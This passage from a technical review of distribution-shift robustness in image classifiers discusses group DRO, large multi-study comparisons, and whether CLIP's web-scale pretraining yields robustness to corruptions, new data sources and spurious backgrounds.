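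They then checked each part of the data in turn, reweighting the cases so that a change in one part would not show up as a change in another. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Even after correcting for age and sex, three of the 27 categories of skin condition had significantly different frequencies. The images also differed after correcting for age, sex and condition, for example in the number of photographs per case. Among women over 65 with one common type of benign growth, the median was three in the American data and five in the Colombian data, though this comparison covers only 79 cases.

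Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift because the new setting directly affects several parts of the data. None of the conditions that would preserve fairness held. But their tests can miss a change if there are too few cases, and they depend on an assumed causal diagram, so finding no change would not prove that fairness will carry over.

A second case, which uses hospital records rather than images, shows that a correction can widen the gap between groups on a new data source. Researchers trained a model on patients in general intensive care to predict who would stay longer than three days, then tested it on patients in cardiac units. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about seven points in both places, but patients aged 45–64 did relatively badly in general units and relatively well in cardiac ones. Adjusting the predictions to equalise the odds reduced the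 gap to 0.8 points in general units but increased it to 11.4 in cardiac units, because the adjustment compensated for a disadvantage that patients aged 45–64 did not have there.

Schrouff and colleagues conclude that correcting a model on the original data guarantees fairness elsewhere only in special cases, mainly when only the mix of patients changes. They recommend collecting some data early from the places where a model will be used. Even a small labelled sample can show whether a shift is simple or compound.

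### Do methods for the worst group help with unseen sources?

Koh and colleagues tested the reverse, whether training for the worst known group prepares a model for a source absent from its training data. They used group DRO on the ten WILDS datasets, treating each training hospital, camera or region as a group.

Group DRO helped on only one dataset, a collection of online comments in which every group appears in training. It raised worst-group accuracy there from 56.0% to 70.0%. The other nine datasets all involve sources absent from training, and group DRO scored below ERM on every one. On wheat fields in new places, for example, it scored 47.9%, compared with 51.2% for ERM. Some of the losses are smaller than the variation between training runs, but nine losses out of nine are unlikely to be due to chance.

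CORAL and IRM, which try to make features work alike across groups, also did better than ERM on the comments, at 65.6% and 66.3%. But Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their implementation, which sampled the minority comments more often during training. Giving a rare group more weight in this way is impossible if the group is absent from the training data.

The mathematics of group DRO supports the same conclusion, because lowering the worst group's loss protects only against mixtures of the known groups. Suppose ERM has error rates of 5, 8 and 20% at three training hospitals, and group DRO changes these to 9, 10 and 11%. No mixture of patients from the three hospitals can now have an error rate above 11%. A fourth hospital that stains its tissue differently is not a mixture of the other three, so this limit does not apply to it. Group DRO also raised the error rate at two of the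 three hospitals, and it may do the same at the fourth if that hospital resembles those two.

Group DRO might still help if the new source resembles the worst training group more than the others. That would take luck, or training data from so many sources that most new ones resemble at least one of them. Koh and colleagues hope that future methods will make better use of datasets with many domains, but in their own experiments, data from hundreds of wildlife cameras was not enough for group DRO to help.

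The worst training group may also be a poor guide because its data is noisy. Koh and colleagues give an example from outside vision, using records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. A model that predicted whether they had one did worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training models only on the groups with the worst performance did not help, and the researchers suspect that biased policing had made the records for these groups less reliable. A method that keeps adding weight to such a group can lose accuracy on other groups while improving little on this one.

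The group that a model handles worst on a new source may not stand out in the training data. A method that balances groups would have had almost no gap to correct between women and men in CheXpert, or between regions in the training years of FMoW's satellite images. Combining shifts does not always widen the gaps between groups. In WILDS's product reviews, differences between subpopulations were about the same for new users as for known ones. Koh and colleagues recommend testing a model on the combination of shifts it will face in use, because separate tests for new sources and for known groups can both miss a gap that appears only when the two are combined.

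## What do studies that vary several shifts under one protocol find?

Much of the evidence on whether robustness carries over comes from comparing papers that differ in more than the shift they study. Tuning may explain much of the gap between two published scores for group DRO on Waterbirds. How well ImageNet-C predicts results on ImageNetV2 depends on the measure. If a method helps with blur in one paper and fails on new hospitals in another, the cause may be a difference in the shift, the network, the tuning or the measure.

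*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) describes how robustness research split into communities with their own tests and conflicting advice. For example, several papers report that scale reliably helps with natural shifts, while another argues that extensive pretraining can do harm. One remedy is to train many models the same way and test them all under several shifts. Three large studies have done this, although none covers corruptions, new data sources and subpopulations equally well.

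### Nineteen methods under three shifts

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe each image x by a list of K attributes, such as shape, colour or hospital. One attribute is the label that the model must predict. The distribution of images and attributes is then

p(y¹, …, yᴷ, x) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) · p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ)

They assume that a shift changes only the first factor, which gives the frequency of each combination of attributes. Images with the same attributes look the same in training and testing. In the test set, all attribute values are equally common and independent of each other. The training set departs from this in one of three ways:

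- **Spurious correlation:** for example, most of the hearts are red and most of the ellipses are blue.
- **Low-data drift:** some values of an attribute are rare, such as when only a handful of the shapes are red.
- **Unseen data shift:** some values are missing altogether, although the model sees at least two others.

Spurious correlation and low-data drift are subpopulation shifts. An unseen value can be either a missing subpopulation or a new data source, depending on the attribute. The attribute is the hospital in Camelyon17 and the camera's location in iWildCam. Noise or fog could also be an attribute in this scheme, but Wiles and colleagues did not include a corruption benchmark.

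The study covered more than 85,000 models trained on six datasets: Camelyon17, iWildCam and four simpler collections such as dSprites, which contains plain geometric shapes. The 19 methods included five architectures, pretraining on ImageNet, four standard sets of augmentations (including AugMix), and domain-generalisation methods such as CORAL, IRM and DANN. Another method used CycleGAN, a network that learns to change one attribute of an image while keeping the rest, for example by turning a red heart blue. The altered images can supply combinations of attributes that the training set lacks.

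For spurious correlation and low-data drift, Wiles and colleagues measured success as the percentage change from a baseline ResNet, averaged over datasets and five training runs. For unseen data, they ranked the methods from 1 to 19 on each dataset, which gives the order of the methods but not the size of the differences between them.

CycleGAN was consistently best under spurious correlation, and pretraining was consistently best under low-data drift. Under unseen data shift, pretraining and the standard ImageNet augmentations (such as random cropping) ranked best overall, but pretraining was the best method only on the simple datasets. On Camelyon17, augmentation or DANN did best, and on iWildCam the best choice was a vision transformer or a multilayer perceptron, a much simpler network.

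Augmentations helped most when they imitated an attribute that varied in the data. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simple datasets but harmful on Camelyon17. The Camelyon17 result is surprising because earlier work found that varying the colours sometimes helps with differently stained tissue. The discrepancy may come from the strength of the colour changes or from how each team chose its settings.

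The choice of label also made a large difference. On dSprites, every method generalised perfectly when the task was to recognise colour and some shapes were missing from training, but they did not when the task was to recognise shape and some colours were missing. Both are "unseen data" shifts, so the type of shift alone is not enough to predict how hard it will be.

Wiles and colleagues conclude that the field has made progress over ordinary training (ERM). The large gains came mostly from pretraining and augmentation, and domain-generalisation methods rarely did much better than ordinary augmentation, so their conclusion conflicts less with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz than it seems to.

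The gains may be overstated because Wiles and colleagues chose each method's settings using validation images from the same distribution as the test set, which a developer preparing for an unknown shift would not have. For unseen data shift on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, they instead used a separate validation set that matched neither the training nor the test images. With smaller training sets, standard augmentations performed poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN still helped.

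### Corruptions and natural shifts measured on the same networks

Wenzel and colleagues did include corruptions. They took nine architectures already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them (continued training them on a new dataset) more than 31,000 times, varying the amount of data, the augmentation and the training settings. They formed 172 pairs from 36 datasets, training a network on one dataset in each pair and testing it on the other, which had the same classes. Most of the pairs are data-source shifts, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, or animals photographed by cameras in different places.

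For each network, the researchers measured classification error, log-likelihood, calibration error, error under two strengths of adversarial attack, and "demographic disparity". Demographic disparity compares a network's predictions for two groups of images that an algorithm picks out. The groups may have no meaning to a person, so it is not a measure of fairness or worst-group accuracy. The researchers took all these measurements on standard and naturally shifted test images, and all but the adversarial ones on standard images altered by 17 corruptions at five severities.

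This gave 16 measures per network. To see how many different things these captured, Wenzel and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many correlated measures by a few hidden factors. It approximates each measure c_i as

c_i ≈ λ_i1·f_1 + … + λ_ik·f_k

where f_1 to f_k are the factors and each loading λ shows how strongly a measure depends on a factor. They kept four uncorrelated factors, and the loadings gave each one a clear interpretation.

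| Factor | Measures that depend on it |
|---|---|
| General accuracy | Classification error and log-likelihood on all images, and adversarial error |
| Natural shift | Almost every measure on naturally shifted images, and no others |
| Calibration | Calibration error |
| Invariance | Demographic disparity |

The measures on corrupted images depended on almost the same factors as those on standard images, and hardly at all on the natural-shift factor. In these networks, a corruption test therefore mostly measured general accuracy and did not capture what made some networks better than others on images from a new source.

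The analysis pools networks trained on all 36 datasets, which is a weakness. Networks make more errors on a hard dataset whether or not the images are corrupted, so part of the general-accuracy factor may reflect how hard the datasets are. Wenzel and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate analysis by calculating rank correlations within each pair of datasets and averaging them.

Error on the standard test set had the highest average correlation with error under natural shift, at 0.49, followed closely by error on corrupted images, at 0.44. To find out whether the corruption test added anything, the study fitted a line to predict each network's error under natural shift from its error on the standard test set, then correlated error on corrupted images with the residuals. That correlation was 0.01. This adjustment is close to effective robustness, except that the line was fitted to all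 the networks, including those trained with AugMix.

Error on other naturally shifted datasets was a better predictor than standard error, and it remained useful after the adjustment. A developer with a limited testing budget would therefore learn more from a second real source of images than from a set of corruptions. Corruption tests predicted more when a network trained on artificial images, such as clip art, was tested on photographs than when a network trained on photographs was tested on artificial images.

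### Conclusions that hold only for some datasets

The 204-model study found that accuracy under shift closely follows standard accuracy, and later work suggested that this might be a general pattern. Wenzel and colleagues saw it in only some of their tasks. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, they found four patterns:

- a rising line, as with photographs and drawings of household objects, and with FMoW's satellite images
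- a nearly vertical line, where networks with almost the same standard accuracy differed widely under shift, as on Camelyon17
- a flat line near zero, where every network failed on the new source
- a shapeless cloud, as with some pairs of wildlife cameras

The results never showed a falling line, where networks with higher standard accuracy do worse on the new source, so choosing the network with the best standard accuracy was never systematically harmful. But where the line is vertical, a developer can't use standard accuracy to predict which network will do well on the new source. Effective robustness isn't useful there either, because the baseline predicts the same result for every network, and subtracting it leaves their order unchanged.

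Other published rules depended just as much on the dataset. Better-calibrated networks were more accurate under shift in one wildlife task but less accurate on FMoW. Good calibration on standard images was a poor guide to calibration on shifted ones. Calibration on corrupted images was a better guide, so in this case a corruption test did add information about natural shifts.

Comparisons of architectures were harder to interpret. A vision transformer and a ResNet-50 both had an average error of 12.4% on standard test data, but under natural shift the transformer's error was 38.4% and the ResNet's 40.6%. The transformer had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the architecture may not explain the difference.

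Wenzel and colleagues also compared training with and without augmentation. On average, AugMix and RandAugment improved accuracy on standard, corrupted, adversarial and naturally shifted images, most clearly when training data was scarce. These methods helped with both corruptions and natural shifts even though, in the same study, a model's corruption score added almost no information about its performance on natural shifts.

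### What happens when shifts are combined?

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies the three shifts used by Wiles and colleagues both separately and together. When shifts are combined, each affects a different attribute. For example, all but a few of the squares in the training set may be red, the ellipses yellow and the hearts blue, while the backgrounds are only orange or green. The test set then has every combination of shape and colour, as well as purple backgrounds.

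They built 33 such training sets from each of five collections, including dSprites and CelebA, giving 165 pairs of training and test sets. iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17, where several shifts occur naturally, bring the total to 168. They tested 26 algorithms and analysed more than 100,000 models. Twenty were architectures or training methods, and the other six were models trained on images and text, used without further training.

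Combined shifts were harder on average than single ones, and three together were harder than two. The exception was spurious correlation, where adding low-data drift or unseen data caused almost no further drop in performance. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, harder even than those two combined. A possible reason is that a network that already judges shape by colour performs so poorly that a change of background can hardly make it worse. Jeon and colleagues note that in an earlier comparison, OoD-Bench, most specialised methods also remained vulnerable to spurious correlations.

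Adding up the losses from separate tests doesn't reliably predict the loss when shifts occur together. If one shift lowers a model's score by 30 points and another lowers it by 10, the two together may lower it by little more than 30. Shifts can also make each other worse, as time and place did in FMoW.

The training sets were very small. Those with a spurious correlation had 65 images in one collection and 97 in another. The researchers made 1% of the images exceptions to the correlation, or about one image per set. In two collections, the sets with low-data drift were roughly ten times as large as those with a spurious correlation, which would make spurious correlation look harder than it is. Jeon and colleagues therefore based their comparison of shifts mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where the sizes were nearly equal. They also repeated some experiments with up to three times as many images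 and found a similar overall trend.

### Does a method that helps with one shift help with others?

Jeon and colleagues conclude that robustness to one kind of shift usually carries over to the others. They measured each algorithm's accuracy on evenly balanced test sets, subtracted that of a plain ResNet-18 trained on the same data, and averaged the differences for each shift or combination of shifts. Algorithms that did better than the ResNet-18 under one shift tended to do better under the others, even those designed for only one.

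The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of some of these algorithms. "Controlled" covers all the shifts in the five collections, and "real-world" covers iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17.

| Algorithm | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
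| Vision transformer | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |
| AugMix | 69.0 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 68.1 |
| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| Group DRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |

Pretraining on ImageNet raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on the controlled sets by 19 points, far more than any change of algorithm. Augmentation also helped on these sets. Methods such as Group DRO and IRM produced little or no gain that could carry over to other shifts. Group DRO's gain when trained from scratch was about as large as its margin of error, and IRM did worse than the ResNet-18 in every column of the results table.

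The results on real-world data don't clearly support the paper's claim that augmentation performed best overall on both kinds of data. Without pretraining, AugMix and RandAugment scored below the plain ResNet-18. With pretraining, they scored more than six points above it, but that may not be the right comparison. Jeon and colleagues state that every algorithm used a ResNet-18, yet on iWildCam the augmented networks took up as much memory as the ResNet-50 and more than three times as much as the ResNet-18. If they were ResNet-50s, augmentation gained only about half a point on average.

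Some of the consistency between shifts probably has little to do with robustness. Every augmentation method also raised the ResNet-18's accuracy when the training set was balanced and there was no shift. With so few images, a method that makes better use of each one should do better under any shift. Conversely, vision transformers usually need a lot of data, and the one tested did badly on the controlled sets until it was pretrained.

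### Do the three studies contradict each other?

On a quick reading, Jeon and colleagues seem to have found that robustness transfers, Wenzel and colleagues that corruption tests add no information about natural shifts, and Wiles and colleagues that no method works best everywhere. The next table compares what they measured.

| | Wiles and colleagues | Wenzel and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues |
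|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Spurious correlation, low data, unseen values | Corruptions and new data sources | The same three as Wiles and colleagues, alone and combined |
| Mainly compares | Methods | Trained networks | Methods |
| Measure of success | Percentage change from a ResNet, or rank | Correlation between measures | Change in accuracy from a ResNet-18 |
| Controls for standard accuracy? | No | Reports results with and without | No |

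A method that ranks first under spurious correlation and fifth under low-data drift may still beat ordinary training under both. CycleGAN showed roughly this pattern in the tests by Wiles and colleagues, helping most with spurious correlation and less elsewhere. Their results therefore agree with those of Jeon and colleagues about which remedies are broadly useful.

These results differ from those of Wenzel and colleagues mostly because of how the two studies treat standard accuracy. Jeon and colleagues use a form of relative robustness (τ), so a method that only makes models more accurate in general counts as helping with every shift, even though its effective robustness (ρ) would be zero on all of them. Wenzel and colleagues also found, before they adjusted for standard accuracy, that networks that did well on corrupted images tended to do well on new sources.

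Jeon and colleagues could run a similar check on their models. They already chose settings by measuring accuracy on held-out images from each skewed training set. Comparing models with equal accuracy on those images would show whether augmentation adds any robustness beyond that from better learning.

Studies still disagree about group DRO. In tests by Koh and colleagues, it helped with known groups but did worse than ERM on unseen sources. This result is an exception to the tendency that Jeon and colleagues describe. The average that Jeon and colleagues report for group DRO over all shifts is too close to the baseline to overturn Koh and colleagues' result.

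The main experiments in these studies also leave out the pairing of corruptions and subpopulations. In an appendix, Jeon and colleagues added impulse noise, snow or elastic distortion to CelebA portraits and treated each corruption as an attribute that could be linked to the label, rare, or missing from training. Only the missing case resembles an ordinary corruption test, because in the other two the network sees some corrupted images during training. Jeon and colleagues chart the results but draw no separate conclusion from them, and they caution that some of the augmentations they tested may directly imitate the corruptions.

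## Does training on web-scale data make models robust to all three?

In the study by Jeon and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet helped more than any change of algorithm. Pretraining on images from the web can use far more data. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images, about 300 times as many as the standard ImageNet training set contains.

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for text. During training, a "contrastive" loss pulls each image's vector towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. To classify an image x, a developer writes a short text t_c for each class c, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text is closest to the image:

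ŷ = argmax_c cos(f(x), g(t_c))

Here f and g are the image and text networks, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

### How robust was CLIP?

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, tested CLIP on seven natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and two collections of video frames. Every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness (ρ) than models trained on ImageNet, and the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift was up to 75% smaller.

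Part of this gain comes from CLIP's ability to use different class names for each test set, which is useful but is not robustness to a change in the images. One of the video collections has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet model can get it right only by predicting "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". When Radford and colleagues gave CLIP class names suited to each test set, its average ρ rose by about 5 points.

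Fitting a new last layer to ImageNet's training images removed most of CLIP's advantage. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2 but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. Because standard accuracy rose and accuracy under shift did not, ρ fell sharply. A developer who adapts CLIP to a particular dataset can't assume it will keep its zero-shot robustness.

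### What caused the gain?

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. They note that years of work on training techniques had failed to improve robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, citing the 204-model study and a large comparison by Djolonga and colleagues (2021).

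They ruled out the number of images as the explanation, based on earlier experiments with random subsets, including those by Taori and colleagues. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained one model on the images with these captions and another on the same images with class labels. Both fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not ρ.

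Fang and colleagues next kept the varied images but removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, which contains nearly 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr. They started with a network trained on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The fine-tuned network was 35.7% accurate on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models had similar ρ.

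Changing the prompts altered ρ only by lowering accuracy, much as mixing in random guesses would. Models trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the training images is the main cause of robustness, and that language helps indirectly because captions allow training on varied images that nobody has labelled.

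*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that language plays a larger role. It cites research in which models trained on captions transferred better to new tasks than models trained on images alone, when there was enough data and the captions were descriptive and consistent. Transfer to new tasks is a different measure from ρ, so these results need not contradict those of Fang and colleagues.

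A problem with the baseline is harder to dismiss. Shi and colleagues found that models trained on YFCC mostly look more robust when ImageNet is the standard test, as it was for Fang and colleagues. Some of the gain attributed to varied data may therefore come from the choice of standard test. That choice has less effect on the comparisons between models trained on the same images with and without captions.

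These experiments also leave open which property of the data matters, and whether the same property matters after fine-tuning. To address both questions, *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) pretrains networks on ImageNet, on the nature photographs of iNaturalist or on synthetic images, changing one property of the pretraining data at a time. It then fine-tunes them on wildlife photographs from iWildCam and tests them on photographs from cameras absent from the fine-tuning data. This is closer to how a wildlife survey would use a pretrained model than zero-shot testing is.

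### Had the models already seen the test?

ImageNet-Sketch is a distribution shift for a model trained on photographs, but the web contains many sketches. If CLIP trained on many of them, a high score on ImageNet-Sketch may reflect familiarity with sketches rather than robustness to distribution shift.

Radford and colleagues searched for copies of test images in CLIP's training data. Across 35 datasets, the median share of test images with a near-copy was 2.2%, and removing those images rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But a training image can make a test easier without being a copy. Zero-shot CLIP was only 88% accurate on handwritten digits, for which the researchers found almost no similar training images. A simple logistic regression on raw pixels did better, although it was trained on labelled digits.

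Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed similar images as well as copies. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, after removing near-duplicates within it and adding ImageNet's training images. They measured the similarity s of two images by comparing their vectors in a CLIP model. For each test image t_i, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set,

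s_i = max_{x ∈ ImageNet} s(t_i, x)

and removed every web image x with s(t_i, x) > s_i. The test images were then no closer to the web data than they were to ImageNet.

For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full dataset. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would score about 14%, so roughly 85% of CLIP's advantage remained. Removing images similar to any of six test sets lowered accuracy by five points on ImageNet-R and by about one point on ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, but did not lower it on ObjectNet.

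Removing close matches still leaves other images in the same style. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats may stay in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. At least 6.4% of the training set left by the 2023 method were renditions.

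They then built a training set of 57 million images, almost all of them photographs, and compared it with other sets of the same size. They also removed photographs from the rendition tests and renditions from the photograph tests. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
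| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When trained without renditions such as drawings and paintings, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The relative loss was much the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect a similar loss with larger ones. Photographs helped somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

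The result for photographs is more favourable to CLIP. The model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as models trained on unfiltered web images, so exposure to other styles can't explain the gain on these datasets. Exposure to unusual photographs might explain it, because the training data could still include images like ObjectNet's, such as chairs seen from odd angles. Filtering those out would require listing everything unusual about ObjectNet, which would be much harder than defining a style.

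### Corruptions that are rare on the web

Tests on ordinary corruptions have the same problem. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed images in LAION. A web-trained model may have seen similar images in training, so a high score on ImageNet-C is hard to interpret.

They built a replacement with six distortions that are unlikely to occur naturally, each at five strengths:

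- **mosaic:** small pictures of similar colour replace the tiles of the image
- **glitched:** strips of the image and its colour channels shift sideways
- **vertical lines:** short coloured strokes replace the image
- **geometric shapes:** hundreds of shapes cover the object
- **stickers:** small patches of other photographs cover the object
- **luminance checkerboard:** neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker

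LAION-C's images come from ImageNet's validation set, and the task has 16 broad classes, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from the web data and ImageNet-C about 40. This supports the claim that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar, but it doesn't prove that the web contains nothing like them.

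Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, seeing each image for 2.5 seconds. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G is a large vision transformer, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models that handle text and images.

| Model or observer | All six | Mosaic | Checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
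| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 57.8 | 52.6 | 98.6 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| Best human | 55.2 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Average human | 47.0 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

The best model beat the best human score by 12 points. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the best human score combines results from different people. People no longer had the broad advantage that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018. People kept a small lead on mosaics and glitched images but were far behind on checkerboards, shapes and stickers. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so we can't judge current models by their scores.

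Factors other than web-scale data also helped. A ViT-B/16 transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored 47.1%, while a ConvNeXt-B convolutional network pretrained on LAION scored 42.3%, despite being two points more accurate on clean images. A small CLIP transformer pretrained on LAION, ViT-B/32, scored 36.4%, only three points more than EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet alone. These models also differ in architecture, size and training method, so their scores can't isolate the effect of the data.

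Li and colleagues also checked that the distorted images still contained enough information by fine-tuning a large CLIP model on the same distortions. This raised its average from about 57% to 88%, so there is room for improvement.

Stickers cover 66% to 92% of the object, depending on the strength, and Li and colleagues suspect some models recognise these images from what remains of the background. If so, relying on the background helps with corruption but could hurt on a subpopulation with unusual backgrounds.

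### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

Early results suggested that CLIP was relatively robust to spurious correlations. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) tested 89 models on images that lacked the usual cues for their class, such as a typical background. Zero-shot CLIP models did much better on these images than their accuracy on images with strong cues would predict. As in the tests by Radford and colleagues, the advantage shrank when a new last layer was fitted to ImageNet.

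The cues in such tests usually come from ImageNet, and CLIP may have learned different ones from web data. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test, CounterAnimal, to find these. They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept the animals for which a CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the background where the model was most accurate in the easy group and those with the background where it was least accurate in the hard group. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. The test has 45 animals and about 13,000 photographs.

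Other CLIP models had the same weakness. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of them. B, L and bigG are model sizes, from smallest to largest. DataComp and DFN are web datasets with stricter filtering than LAION, and the number after each dataset name is roughly the number of image-text pairs.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
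| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 |

Five times as much LAION data barely changed the drop in accuracy, while larger models and better-filtered data roughly halved it. Wang, Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that size and data quality improve robustness. But higher accuracy alone would produce much of this change. On the log-odds scale used for effective robustness, the drop shows little trend. For every model in the table, the odds of a correct answer are between 2.1 and 2.5 times as high on the easy group as on the hard group.

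Models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy between the easy and hard groups than CLIP models did. This reverses the earlier finding, but the comparison is biased against CLIP. Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they designed CounterAnimal around CLIP, and they chose its animals and backgrounds based on a CLIP model's failures. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias because it consists of images that ResNet-50 models misclassified. Together, the two results suggest that each kind of model is most vulnerable to the correlations in its own training data.

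The background may not explain the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) removed the backgrounds from CounterAnimal's photographs, and two strong CLIP models still had gaps of about 10 and 6 points between the groups. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traces many of the errors to changes in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar animals. For example, an animal on grass may be further away than one on snow, or facing a different direction. The paper introduces a test, COVAR, that systematically varies objects and backgrounds to separate these causes.

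Waterbirds controls for this better because its birds are pasted onto the backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. The model had never trained on Waterbirds, so it must have learned the link between waterbirds and water elsewhere. CLIP's worst-group accuracy is about what Yang and colleagues found for ordinary training on the skewed dataset, and far below the best results with group DRO.

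Training on captions also creates new ways for models to fail. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers but much worse when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the image contained misleading text. Larger CLIP models did better on both counts. Zaazou and Thomas (2026) report that the image networks of both CLIP and SigLIP 2, which uses newer training methods, are still vulnerable to correlations between objects and backgrounds.

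### Do the same models gain on all three?

None of these studies tests the same models in the same condition on corruptions, new sources and subpopulations. LAION-C and CounterAnimal are the closest match, as both include three CLIP designs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| CLIP model | LAION-C | CounterAnimal, easy | CounterAnimal, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, trained on LAION | 36.4 | 72.9 | 48.7 |
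| ViT-H/14, trained on LAION | 57.3 | 85.7 | 73.1 |
| ViT-L/14, trained by OpenAI | 57.8 | 85.4 | 70.3 |

The two larger models did better on both tests, so larger models seem to be more accurate under both corruption and misleading backgrounds. But Li and colleagues tested versions fine-tuned on ImageNet, while Wang, Lin and colleagues tested zero-shot versions. The difference matters because CLIP lost much of its effective robustness after it was fitted to ImageNet. The ViT-B/32 may also look worse than it should on CounterAnimal, because the photographs were chosen using a model of the same design.

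CLIP's gain on new data sources varies by source. It was large on ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 and larger on renditions, though mostly because CLIP's training data included renditions. On GeoDE's household objects, CLIP improved accuracy in every region but did not narrow the gap between Europe and Africa.

Accuracy has therefore risen under all three kinds of shift. The evidence that it has risen by more than general accuracy predicts is strongest for photographs from new sources. LAION-C reports accuracy without correcting for performance on clean images, and CounterAnimal shows little improvement on the log-odds scale as CLIP models grow. A fair comparison would train one architecture separately on ImageNet and on web images, then measure ρ on all three kinds of shift before and after fine-tuning.

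## Why does robustness carry over in some cases and not in others?

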